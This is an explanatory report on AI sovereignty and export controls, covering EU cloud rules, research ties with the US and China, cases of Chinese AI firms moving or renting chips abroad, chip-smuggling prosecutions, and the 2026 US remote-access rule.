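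The Commission would sort cloud services into four levels of independence. The first and lowest requires data to stay in European data centres. The second requires that no government outside the EU can switch the service off. The third requires European headquarters, control and staff, and the fourth adds conditions on hardware. The Commission expects 70% of government data to need only the first level, 20% the second and 9% the third, which leaves about 1% for the fourth.

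American companies can therefore keep most of the business. The draft, which is not yet law, does not limit who may build the new data centres either, and the European Pirate Party has warned that it could strengthen the big American companies. Building faster conflicts with becoming more independent, because the companies with the most money to build are the ones Europe wants to depend on less. In November the two members of the European Parliament responsible for the bill also criticised it. They think companies could shop around for the country with the easiest certification, and want common standards and accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Some non-European companies consider even the current draft discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development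 act* (2026).

### Hosts, buyers and builders

Countries outside Europe have entered the race with the resources they have most of, which in the Gulf are energy and money. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced a one-gigawatt data centre with several American partners, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, the same month. An Abu Dhabi institute has published its own Falcon models, though they have not kept up with the leading ones. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 added a risk that few investors had accounted for.

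India offers engineers and an enormous number of users. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam. The government's own AI programme, budgeted at about $1.2 billion, rents chips at subsidised prices to start-ups such as Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages. India is therefore mainly a market for AI and a host for data centres, with a modest effort to build its own models.

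South Korea has more bargaining power than one would expect from its AI models, because two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The country supplies Nvidia and is also one of its major customers. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and the country's largest companies. Japan sells essential chip-making materials and machines, and subsidises Rapidus, a new company that aims to make advanced chips in Japan.

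South-East Asia takes part mostly by hosting data centres. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has become one of the region's largest data-centre hubs. Some of the customers are Chinese companies that rent American chips they cannot buy, which is why the US government has taken an interest in export licences for the region.

These countries are in an open-ended commercial competition for investment, customers and a place in the supply chain, and many of them can do well at once. None is trying to overtake OpenAI or DeepSeek, and the US and China remain the only countries building frontier models.

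### What sovereign AI can achieve

"Sovereign AI" is a country's effort to control the chips, data centres and models it depends on. Governments use the phrase for very different things, from a national chip industry to a chatbot that speaks the local language. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring it by the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from its own sources and the equivalent share for frontier models, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A country that uses 100 units of computing power and controls 30 of them scores 0.3 on the first measure.

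It is hard to decide what counts as a country's own AI capability. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power, where a country that buys fighter jets but cannot build them still relies on the seller. By that standard, a French data centre full of Nvidia chips would add nothing to France's score, and even the United States would lose points because it depends on factories in Taiwan and on ASML's machines.

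South Korea ran into the same problem in January 2026, in a government contest to build a sovereign model. Officials eliminated the internet company Naver partly because its entry used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Every team trained on Nvidia chips, and none was eliminated for it. The officials required teams to be self-reliant only in what Korean companies could realistically make themselves.

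It is more useful to ask which dangers a country can protect itself from when it owns the data centre but not the chip design:

| Danger | Does owning the data centre help? |
|---|---|
| A foreign government demands the data | Yes, if no foreign company controls the operator |
| A foreign company withdraws its AI service | Yes, if the country already has the weights of another model |
| The United States stops exporting chips | For a few years, until the chips wear out or fall too far behind |
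| The best models are closed to foreigners | No |

For tax records and hospital files, the first two rows matter most, and a country can address both at moderate cost. The last row is expensive to address, and spending on data centres does not protect against it. A government that buys 50,000 Nvidia chips gains time and a more reliable service, but not the independence it may promise voters.

### Research links with the two powers

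If the world were dividing into two systems, the split would probably appear early in research, because scientists choose their partners more freely than companies choose suppliers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) looks for such a split in nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year, it counts how many papers each pair of countries wrote together and how often they cited each other.

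Raw counts are misleading because large countries have more of everything. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but the 52 were 15% of Tunisia's international papers and the 198 were 5% of Italy's. So Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year, in which every country kept, on average, its number of partners and its total of joint papers. The strength of a link is then

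z = (actual number − average number in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks.

From 2017 to 2021 the United States had research links much stronger than chance would produce (z above 2) with 46 countries. China had such links with 17, including Pakistan and Vietnam. The link between the United States and China did not meet that threshold. Since 2008, American and Chinese scientists have written more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and the number kept rising. But it rose more slowly than the two countries' growing output would predict, and the shortfall has widened since 2000.

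Gallo and colleagues also traced how the 30 most productive countries moved between 2000 and 2021:

| Direction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China, with no clear trend for the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

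Gallo and colleagues conclude that AI research is polarising into two spheres, with the third group as a bridge. The evidence for polarisation holds for the United States and China themselves but is weaker for other countries. The method rescales each country's path before sorting it, so the table shows direction but little about strength. India, for example, moved away from the United States but still worked with it far more than chance would predict. Some placements are also unstable. Australia moves to the group that approached both powers when Gallo and colleagues use a corrected version of their model.

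Taiwan's scientists drew closer to China while its factories made Nvidia's best chips, so a country's research partners are a poor guide to whose technology it uses or whose side it would take. The papers in this study end in 2021, before the chip controls and ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether those events pushed countries into blocs.

One result is that Europe's most productive countries have strong research links with smaller neighbours but not with each other, and are drifting further apart. The same division that makes it hard for European companies to grow seems to exist in European laboratories too.

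### Do countries have to choose?

Chinese open-weight models let countries avoid choosing between the US and China. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, after which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. American officials were very concerned about the Chinese hardware, but the use of Chinese weights did not stop the partnership.

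Other countries have made similar combinations. Singapore's national AI programme built earlier versions of its model for South-East Asian languages on American models, and a 2025 version on Qwen. India banned TikTok in 2020, but in January 2025 its technology minister announced that India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app that month because the app sends users' data to China. An Italian company could still download the model's weights and run them in Milan without sending data to anyone.

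Governments have less choice over hardware. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install thousands of Huawei's AI chips, but the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. Washington had just warned companies around the world about using those chips. A government that wants American chips has to avoid angering the US, which licenses them, and Huawei has few to offer instead because it cannot meet demand in China.

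Most countries therefore rely on American chips but can choose their models from an open market. This arrangement suits smaller countries, and it has lasted partly because neither power has tried hard to end it. Washington could sell chips only to buyers who agree not to run Chinese models on them. Huawei could eventually export chips in large numbers, which would give governments a real choice of supplier and give both powers a reason to demand that they choose. Chinese companies could also stop publishing the weights of their best models. Countries could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but within a year or two those would be outdated and the countries would be looking for a supplier again.

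## Why do AI firms go abroad when the rules are against it?

AI firms go abroad against the rules when they expect the gains to exceed the expense of moving and the likely penalty. Chinese developers mostly want American chips and American money, while Nvidia wants Chinese customers. Much of what they do abroad is lawful, or was lawful when they did it. Smuggling also happens on a large scale, but the people who have pleaded guilty in the best-known cases are middlemen, not AI developers. Several firms have given up customers or withheld products when the rules made a market too risky, so the rules do sometimes deter them.

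### What pulls firms abroad

Chinese start-ups have good reason to want American investors. American AI start-ups raised nearly $270 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times as much as Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall* (2026). A few giant deals probably account for much of that total, so ordinary start-ups' chances of raising money differ by less than this ratio. But the US government restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, so a founder in Beijing cannot easily raise this money while the company is legally Chinese.

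Singapore offers a way around that problem. In The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* (2026), Tan Yinglan, who runs a venture capital firm in Singapore, says Chinese founders come for Western capital, American frontier models and customers around the world. Access to these models matters because OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve customers in China.

Firms use foreign data centres mainly to get chips. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so many people signed up that the company stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours because it did not have enough chips to serve them. Buyers of large servers with Chinese chips were waiting up to six months, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Customers Moonshot turns away can immediately switch to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

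Access to skilled people can draw AI firms abroad or keep them at home. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research with Google and Meta before building a company in China. Cheap electricity abroad attracts American companies more than Chinese ones, which have plenty at home. It helps explain why OpenAI and its partners chose Abu Dhabi for a data centre.

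Firms also go abroad for lighter rules, though these are often not the host country's own. As of March 2026, exporters needed no American licence to ship Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. Those countries attracted Chinese companies largely because the US allowed these exports.

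### When the move pays

A simple rule captures most of this. A firm goes abroad if

G > M + p × F,

where G is the gain from going, M is the cost of moving, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the penalty's size. Suppose that moving costs $40 million in legal fees, severance pay and lost time, and that the firm sees a 10% chance of a penalty that would cost it $500 million. The expected cost is 40 + 0.1 × 500 = $90 million, so a firm that expects to gain $80 million stays at home.

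A rival can change that answer. Suppose two similar firms each earn $200 million at home if both stay there. If only one goes abroad, it earns another $80 million there and uses the chips and money it gets to take customers from the other, whose profit falls to $140 million. If both go, they share the foreign market, and each earns $50 million there and $190 million at home. The table shows one firm's profit in millions of dollars, before subtracting the expected cost of $90 million.

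| | Rival stays home | Rival goes abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays home | 200 | 140 |
| Firm goes abroad | 280 | 240 |
| Gain from going | 80 | 100 |

When one firm goes abroad, it lowers its rival's profit from going too, but lowers the rival's profit from staying home much more. The rival's gain from going, before costs, therefore rises from $80 million to $100 million. Neither firm would go first, but each would follow the other. If both go, each ends up with $150 million after costs, compared with $200 million if both had stayed. This is the same stag hunt that RAND found in the race between governments.

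By the same arithmetic, enforcement gets harder once a few firms have left. An 8% chance of being penalized is enough to keep the first firm at home, but it takes a 12% chance to hold back a firm whose rival has already gone. A government that severely punishes an early case, rather than overlooking it, may therefore prevent many more.

Real firms don't know p, and the person who decides often doesn't bear the penalty. A company may profit while an employee risks prison, or an executive may earn a bonus while shareholders pay the fine.

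### Five ways to operate abroad

Firms can reach foreign markets and suppliers without moving at all, and the legal position differs for each method.

| Method | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moving the company's legal home (redomiciling) | Lawful in the new country; the old one may dispute it |
| Renting computing power abroad | Lawful in most cases until recently; now disputed |
| Selling products adapted to the rules | Lawful if the product stays under the limits or has a licence |
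| Publishing open weights worldwide | Generally lawful; disputed if the developer distilled a rival's model without permission |
| Diverting controlled goods | Illegal |

Publishing weights is the cheapest of these options and costs almost nothing. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back. American export rules have never covered open weights, so any restraint is more likely to come from Beijing, which could limit foreigners' access to Chinese AI.

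Nvidia has been the main seller of adapted products, such as the A800, H800 and H20. In December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that this approach no longer worked because Chinese buyers "won't accept" degraded chips (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). Buyers have since seemed less selective. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards in autumn 2026, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. That is more than ten times what Nvidia earned from its licensed data-centre chips in China in the quarter to October.

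A large firm can also try to change the rule. Huang made his remark on the day he met Trump and Republican senators to argue for selling better chips to China, and five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there. The timing does not prove that the lobbying worked, but a company of Nvidia's size can easily afford to try. Few start-ups can, so they are more likely to move abroad.

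### Manus goes to Singapore

Manus is the clearest case of a company that moved to escape both American and Chinese rules. Chinese engineers at its parent company, Butterfly Effect, built an AI agent that plans and carries out complex tasks and launched it in March 2025. In May the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. In July Manus closed its offices in China and laid off dozens of employees. *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Reuters, 2026) cites sources who said the company then moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators for approval. As a Singaporean company, Butterfly Effect could avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on moving technology and capital abroad.

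Manus's gain was large and quick. Eight months after the launch, it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, as Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus. Press reports put the price at about $2 billion, though some earlier reports said up to $3 billion. The companies never published the terms.

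Whether the sale was lawful depends on the country. Meta said it "complied fully with applicable law", and Singapore's government found no breach of Singaporean law, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026, and in April Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale. Chinese regulators have not explained their reasons in detail.

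The founders probably misjudged the chance of a penalty rather than the gain. That was an easy mistake, because China rarely orders companies to undo completed deals. The penalty fell harder on the founders than on the investors. Reuters' sources said that the authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. Tencent and two venture capital firms, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, bought Manus back for $2 billion, roughly what Meta had paid, and the company has been independent again since 1 September. In October Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to Reuters' *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026).

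Brian Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, calls Manus an "extreme outlier" and says most Chinese AI firms keep their base in China and open a second headquarters or an international subsidiary. Official figures show a wider movement to Singapore, though they cover all industries, not only AI. Chinese companies made 20.6% of the fixed-asset investment commitments that Singapore recorded in 2025, up from 2.5% the year before, according to CNA's *‘Killing the chicken to scare the monkey’* (2026).

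### Chips in other people's data centres

Chinese developers rely heavily on computers abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that they rent the equivalent of more than a million Nvidia H100 chips there. Malaysia is the best-known location. In June 2024 its trade minister announced that ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub in the country.

Chinese money also reaches data-centre operators indirectly. In 2024 Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, lent money to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company with about $2.14 billion in assets at the end of that year. Speedmatrix pledged its whole business as security, according to Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026). Such loans are ordinary business finance, but this one became controversial because Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, which American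 authorities suspect of diverting chips.

Until Washington's restrictions of November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. American rules controlled where chips went, so a chip in Malaysia did not count as having gone to China, even if a Chinese company was using it. Critics see this as a loophole. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, grouped "remote access workarounds" with chip smuggling as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Evading a rule is legally different from violating it, and much of the argument about Chinese companies abroad is about which they have done.

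### Moonshot and Thailand

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of acquiring servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using GB300 systems in Thailand to train its models. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, which American companies may not sell to China without a licence. If Moonshot has such servers in China, somebody very likely broke American law to get them there. It is less clear whether using GB300 systems in Thailand broke any rule in force at the time.

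Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build K3. Some analysts doubt that distillation alone could explain a model of that size, since Fable had been on sale for only a few weeks. Both accusations remain unproven. The Chinese embassy in Washington called them completely unfounded, according to MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026).

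Later reports support the claim that Moonshot used restricted chips, but they do not show where the chips were. The Information's sources said that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips and combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough. Chinese cloud companies have data centres in several countries, so the chips could have been inside or outside China.

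Documents filed with regulators in Beijing give an idea of how much the chips are worth to Moonshot. The company signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for 432 million yuan, or about $65 million, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Standard. That was roughly 350% above the going rate per server in the United States, where a comparable customer would have paid about $14 million. Part of the difference of some $50 million may cover electricity and support, but most of it probably reflects scarcity.

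A $50 million premium would also compensate a supplier for a 10% chance of losing $500 million, the penalty in the example above. Tighter rules make it riskier to break them, but they also raise the price that buyers will pay someone to do it.

### Super Micro and the smuggling cases

Diverting controlled goods means sending them to a buyer who cannot legally have them, usually by hiding the buyer's identity. Prosecutors have won guilty pleas, including one from Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area trader who admitted to smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and a small company bought or tried to buy chips worth $160.8 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China (Covering Katy News, *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, 2025). More than $50 million in payments came from companies and individuals with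 ties to China. Prosecutors called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025).

One defendant in a related case faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The fine is trivial compared with the scale of this trade, so deterrence has to come from prison and the seizure of the goods.

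The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro, a Californian company that assembles AI servers and accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed South-East Asian company, directed by the defendants, posed as the final user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived Super Micro's compliance staff and American inspectors.

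In October Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial, originally due in November 2026, will start in March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, though the company has received a grand jury subpoena. Its shares fell more than 20% in early trading after the charges became public.

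The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for South-East Asia from the middle of May. According to prosecutors, Liaw wrote to an executive at the South-East Asian company that month, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The rule never took effect, but about a fifth of the servers, by value, moved in the last few weeks before the deadline. If the allegation is true, even people who were already breaking the law hurried to beat a change that would have raised their risk.

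### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the Senate

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singaporean offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. It soon committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export-control breaches. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

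On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist. Officials cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Such a finding requires less evidence than a criminal conviction. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says its subsidiary Apex, also on the list, never diverted controlled chips.

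The case became a national scandal because of Jensen Huang's admitted affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. She faces no public charges, and China calls the claims a smear. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

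On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, and attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", several sales removed from Nvidia. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed took part but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had stopped sales to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about smuggling, and cited reports that Megaspeed's chips had turned up at data centres in Shanghai.

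So the smuggling is no longer in dispute, but Megaspeed's part in it and what Nvidia knew still are. Huang testified that he learned of the Megaspeed investigation at some point in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* (2026), so at least five months passed before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Lawmakers who questioned Teter in private on 2 December said afterwards that his account conflicted with Huang's, according to KIOS' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

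A supplier like Nvidia has a weak incentive to check where its servers end up. It earns the same revenue whether a server stays in Malaysia or moves on to China, and it can truthfully deny knowledge of sales it never examined. That incentive has changed since the scandal began. Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on national security and export controls, and developed software to help detect smuggled chips.

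### Do firms go whatever the rules?

The smuggling cases are a biased sample, because a company that considers a forbidden sale and decides against it does not make the news. They can therefore make the rules seem less effective than they are.

The best evidence of restraint is that Chinese companies held back from buying H200s when Beijing discouraged it, even though they badly want American chips. Their government could withhold licences, contracts and favour, so the expected penalty (p × F) outweighed a strong commercial interest.

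American developers have also given up customers. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China who had found ways to use its models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No law required either step, though Anthropic had security and commercial reasons to keep its models away from Chinese rivals.

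In Europe, companies have tended to delay or withhold products rather than break the law. Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI withdrew the service there and restored it about a month later with changes to its privacy controls. In 2024 Meta declined to release in the EU its Llama models that handle images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Threats to leave altogether are less likely to be carried out. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he dropped the idea within days.

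Similarly, the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found that the EU's 2018 privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear. Abandoning an app costs little, so AI developers with large European revenues would probably respond less drastically. None of this evidence measures how many AI firms move their headquarters because of regulation, which is a much bigger step than withdrawing a product.

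The cases suggest that firms obey a government that has power over their people, money or main market, and test the limits of one that doesn't. This explains why Nvidia took its customer's problems far more seriously once Congress was asking about them, and why a supplier in a third country may accept a risk that an American company would refuse.

Rules can also affect when firms leave. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects the order against Manus to make Chinese founders leave earlier than planned. "If they don’t leave China in time, they might never leave," he told The Straits Times. Beijing has far less Chinese-made technology to claim if founders emigrate before they have built anything, so the order could cause China to lose some start-ups that would otherwise have spent their first year or two there.

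## How far can governments enforce their rules abroad?

Governments can enforce their AI rules abroad when the people they want to control still need something from them. Data centres worldwide want American-designed chips, and Chinese founders who move away usually leave colleagues, investors or customers behind. In 2026, the United States used this kind of power to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres, and China used it to make Meta give up a company in Singapore. Neither government can do much about published model weights or about firms that never depended on it.

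### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around its limits on chip shipments by using chips in third countries. The rule took effect three days after the announcement, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule covers data centres that give a lot of computing power to companies from Macau or from 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. The limit is 12 million TPP, the measure of chip power that BIS uses in its other chip rules. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would exceed it, according to a legal analysis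 in the National Law Review (2026). A contract like the one Moonshot AI signed in August, for 32 B300 servers, would exceed the limit if each server holds the usual eight chips.

BIS adds up the computing power used by all covered customers. Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s and rents 500 to one Chinese lab and 300 to another. Neither lab exceeds the limit alone, but together they do, at about 12.7 million TPP. BIS also counts separate sites together if they share work as one system, even if only a network connects them.

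Three kinds of company need a licence, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026):

1. A supplier needs one to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will exceed the limit. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.
2. A data centre operator needs one if it starts renting chips it already owns to covered customers above the limit. BIS treats the new use as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved and somebody else may have imported them.
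3. An operator that was already serving such customers has 90 days to get one, which means until 17 February 2027.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. How much it restricts Chinese labs will depend on how many applications BIS approves.

### Checking who the customers are

Suppliers must now obtain records from their data centre customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's clients. BIS wants to catch Chinese companies that reorganise or spin off a subsidiary to look foreign. If a data centre does not provide enough information, whether because it keeps poor records or because it has something to hide, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

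The US licence requirement also covers intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is needed to use rented chips to train or supply models for a covered company. A Chinese lab could not avoid the rule by paying a Singaporean contractor to do its training.

The rules are stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries need a licence whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will end up in China. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if their supplier files monthly reports. Google can therefore equip a Malaysian data centre with Nvidia chips without a licence, while a local competitor would need one. But Google would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese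 companies.

BIS exempts recommender systems, software that chooses which products or videos to show each person, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. The system must do nothing else and cannot generate new content. ByteDance, for example, could keep renting chips to recommend videos but not to train its chatbot. The same chips can do both, so BIS may find it hard to check what companies report.

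### What the limit stops

A lab could still train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking within the limit. That training took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, which 758 H100s could do in about six months at a third of their top speed, a common rate in large training runs. But the lab would also need chips for experiments, and a six-month run would put it further behind.

The rule matters much more for the large-scale renting that Chinese companies do now. To keep renting the equivalent of a million or more H100s abroad without licences, they would have to spread that capacity over more than 1,300 data centres that share no work. Training a frontier model that way would be nearly impossible, and even answering customers' questions would be expensive.

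BIS does not treat renting a chip in the United States to a foreign customer as an export, because the chip has not left the country. According to the analysis in the National Law Review, this gap means a Chinese company could rent any number of chips in an American data centre without breaching the export rule. However, Washington can easily question and pressure American cloud companies, so this route is less useful than it looks.

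### Was renting already illegal?

BIS had taken the opposite view of rented computing power for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Its earlier advice, which WilmerHale quotes, was that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). BIS supported the bill, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law. The Senate has not passed it, and it will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it is enacted first. Anyone who challenges the rule in court can ask why BIS lobbied for a power it now claims to have.

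The best defence of the new rule is that BIS has regulated the chips and not the rental service. BIS already controls what foreign buyers may do with American goods, and the rule requires the supplier or owner of the hardware to get the licence. This argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that have been abroad for years. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition a licence obtained within the 90 days would lift.

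Officials also claim that part of the ban has applied since October 2023, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now interprets this as covering any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power remotely, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But the 2023 text did not mention renting computing power, and in 2025 BIS indicated that it would not enforce restrictions on such rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deals "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

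If a court accepted the 2023 claim, much of the renting that companies thought was lawful would turn out to have been illegal. BIS can benefit from the claim without going to court, because an operator that needs licences for future chips has a strong reason not to argue with BIS about chips it already has.

The rule's origin adds to the doubts. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. BIS staff now have to enforce, and perhaps defend in court, a rule that other parts of the government wanted more than BIS did.

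### Beijing objects and Malaysia complies

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It threatened countermeasures but did not name any. The foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". China claimed a similar reach over foreign goods in the rare-earth controls it suspended in 2025.

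Host governments have less room to object. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said two days after the announcement that data centres should comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips illegally. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised that "we will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, which quotes him, also reports an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the restrictions could cut the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

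Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not impose the same limit on Chinese or other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about chips made in Malaysia, so he did not reject the limits on renting. His refusal to extend the condition to Chinese manufacturers suggests that Malaysia will obey American rules about American chips without joining a wider campaign against China.

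Malaysia is willing to comply but lacks the information it needs. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in late November the trade ministry still had no details of data centres' Chinese customers. Operators had never had to disclose them, and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. An operator that rents out only space and power may not know who uses the computers inside. The article adds that the government expects to bring its data centre bill to parliament in 2027. The American deadline will probably pass before Malaysia has a law requiring operators to disclose this information.

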